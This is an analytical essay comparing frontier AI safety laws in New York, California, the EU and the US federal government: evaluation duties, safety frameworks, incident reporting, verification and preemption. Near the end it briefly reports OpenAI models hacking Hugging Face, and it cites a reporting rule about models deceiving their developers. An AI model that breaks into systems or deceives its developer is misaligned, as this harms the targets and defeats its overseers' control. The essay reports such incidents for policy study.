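The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators had agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail.

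The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the original provisions and copies much of California's SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it does not ban releasing a model after a bad evaluation.

New York's law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state can penalise a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement, but it has no corresponding penalty for releasing a model that failed its tests, unless the company's own framework ruled out the release.

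In some ways the law is stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, and the company must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. The law doesn't explicitly give the office power to block a dangerous model.

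California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have barred developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Two state legislatures therefore passed bills containing this idea from the 2023 proposal, but one governor vetoed the bill and the other replaced it.

| Law | Risks it names | Must the developer evaluate? | What follows from a bad result? | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty |
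|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | It must report its red-team results | A report to the government | Federal government | None set in the order |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, duties from August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, societal risks | Yes | Under the code, proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable; the Commission can seek a withdrawal | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
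| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | As its own framework describes | Whatever its own framework promises | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California | As its own framework describes | Whatever its own framework promises | State attorney general; new office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

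### When a promise becomes enforceable

Under the voluntary Seoul commitments alone, a company that broke its promise risked only bad publicity. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and makes it illegal to release a model in violation of it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into a system with concrete duties and penalties.

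The company in the earlier example is a week from release when its tests show that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If its framework says that it will not release such a model until red-teamers consistently fail to get past the filter, launching on schedule would break California law. Its staff could point this out to their managers, and the law protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation to the attorney general.

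If the framework says that the company "will consider the results of red-teaming when deciding on appropriate safeguards", the company can comply with the law by considering the results and then launching the model without making it any safer. That launch would be harder to defend under the EU code, because the safety margin has to account for safeguards that people can defeat.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a specific promise exposes them to lawsuits and a vague one is almost impossible to break. California sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. As under the Seoul commitments, a company can also weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient, though the law requires it to publish any material change and the justification within 30 days.

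It is hard to tell how strongly this affects companies. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone is weak evidence. A $1 million penalty is small beside the cost of delaying a major model. A company's lawyers may still worry about a public finding that it broke a safety law, which could hurt it in other lawsuits.

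The law also discourages companies from promising less. A company must now publish a justification whenever it weakens its framework, and if it operates in Europe, it must also satisfy the AI Office. The ban on misleading statements makes it riskier to describe a loose policy as strict. On balance, the law probably makes companies more likely to keep existing promises and more careful about making new ones. A legal minimum for frameworks, such as a required delay when a model crosses the company's own threshold before safeguards are ready, would remove much of the incentive to promise less.

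AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency without such a minimum as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law could require the delay and still let the company set the threshold.

### Who checks?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, with Scott Singer as lead writer, on 10 November 2026. It examines how California is putting its law into practice. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies report. The evidence is meant to help with a dilemma, since rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

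So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the attorney general dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but later removed it. The Carnegie report calls the law a "critical first step" but agrees that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

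It also treats several basic questions as choices California must make during implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for the problem of vague promises, because if the state accepts a framework in which a company promises only to "consider" its results, other companies will learn that this is enough.

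The people who worked on the report have varied experience of its subject, and some have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in it. One author now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but California said the incident did not meet its law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). To be reportable, a "critical safety incident" generally must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. The Carnegie report recommends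 ensuring that governments receive enough information about serious incidents.

Illinois has gone further on verification with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes this requirement as a first in the United States. California has recently passed two laws on auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the state's law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

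Newsom's administration wants to change this. On 18 November it published recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. These measures would implement much of the 2023 papers' proposals for governments, but they need new legislation.

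### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order created a task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal funding. It cannot overturn a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 remained in force in November 2026, though under its own terms it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

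A federal law could weaken the state rules or go beyond them. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would replace state laws. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. Such an assessment could reveal that a framework commits its developer to too little, and neither California nor New York now requires anyone to check for that.

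The federal government can also restrict a model without any law on evaluations. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The directive followed months of official concern about Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities. It was much harsher than any consequence in the state laws, and there was no published threshold from which Anthropic could have known in advance what result would lead to it.
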